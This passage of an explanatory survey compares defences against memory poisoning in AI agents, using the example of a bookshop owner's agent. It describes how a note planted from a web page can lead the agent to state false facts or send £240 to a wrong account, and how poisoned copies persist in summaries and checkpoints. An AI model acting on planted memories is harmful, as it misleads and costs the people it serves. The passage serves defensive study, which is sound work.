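The firewall rightly lets an agent use outside memories to answer questions, because an agent that couldn't repeat anything from the web would be of little use. But in Xie and colleagues' tests, false facts were the most successful kind of planted memory. If a planted note claims that Harbour Books no longer accepts returns, the agent may tell the owner so, and the owner may keep £600 of unsold books. The gate wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has made no risky tool call.

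A user can also turn a false answer into an instruction. The agent says that Harbour Books uses account 3310, and the owner replies, "Fine, pay that." The owner's confirmation is real, but it is based on the planted note. Xu and colleagues don't cover attacks that trick a user into confirming something. Louck's guarantee doesn't cover biased answers either, though the system can show where a memory came from. If the agent had said that the account number came from a web page, the owner might have phoned the distributor first.

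*SAFE-Mem* applies the check earlier, when the agent retrieves claims from memory. Each claim has a kind, an authority and a scope, and the agent retrieves only claims that are good enough to support the request. A forum post about returns could help answer "What do other shops say about Harbour Books?" but not "What is their returns policy?" This requires the software to judge correctly what kind of support each question needs.

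The firewall can also miss a series of actions that look harmless individually but cause harm together, because it checks each call separately. Xu and colleagues leave such chains to future work.

### Memory shared between agents

When several people or agents share a memory, "user-confirmed" isn't specific enough. If the bookshop's Saturday assistant confirms an order for paper bags, that confirmation shouldn't authorize the owner's agent to pay from the business account. The firewall's rule ties each confirmation to one user, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Louck tested memory shared between agents.

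MemLineage would at least identify which agent wrote an entry by its signature, and it treats messages from agents on untrusted systems as external. Its log is on one machine, though, and Ouyang and Hou haven't evaluated a version shared by several machines. ClawMMU would keep different owners' memories separate unless an owner allows a task to combine them, and combining them would not give any of them more authority.

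Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on a group of agents that received false information. The group completed 95 percent of its tasks with A-MemGuard and 80 percent without it. This suggests that A-MemGuard helps against false information, but the test didn't measure whether one agent could misuse another's permissions.

If one agent sends another a note without its label, the receiving program should treat the note as external, even if the sender had stored it as user-confirmed.

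### Deleting everything derived from a bad entry

If the owner discovers that the web page was false, deleting the note about account 3310 may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that planted memories leave copies when an agent acts on them. Session summaries, caches and old checkpoints could also contain copies.

MemLineage's links could help to find these copies, but according to Hu and colleagues' comparison with ClawMMU, it doesn't invalidate an entry's descendants. ClawMMU would do this with counters:

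1. Every source has a counter $n(s)$, which starts at 0.
2. When the agent derives a memory $m$, the program saves the current counter of every direct or indirect source with it, as $r_m(s)$.
3. If the owner revokes a source, its counter goes up by one.
4. Before using a memory, the program checks that $r_m(s) = n(s)$ for every source of $m$.

The note about account 3310 would have a saved value of 0 for the web page. Once the owner revokes the page, the page's counter is 1, so the note and anything derived from it fail the check. The program checks each copy when the agent tries to use it, so it doesn't have to find the copies in advance. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint can't make the note valid again.

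This works only if the program has recorded every source. It can also invalidate too much, since one bad page would make a summary of a whole day's work fail the check even if the rest came from the owner. If the program has kept the original messages, it could write a new summary without that page.

Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and Hu and colleagues list this as an open problem for ClawMMU. If the £240 has gone to account 3310, the owner has to ask the bank for it back. A log linking each payment to the memories behind it would at least help the owner find any other payments that relied on the same page.
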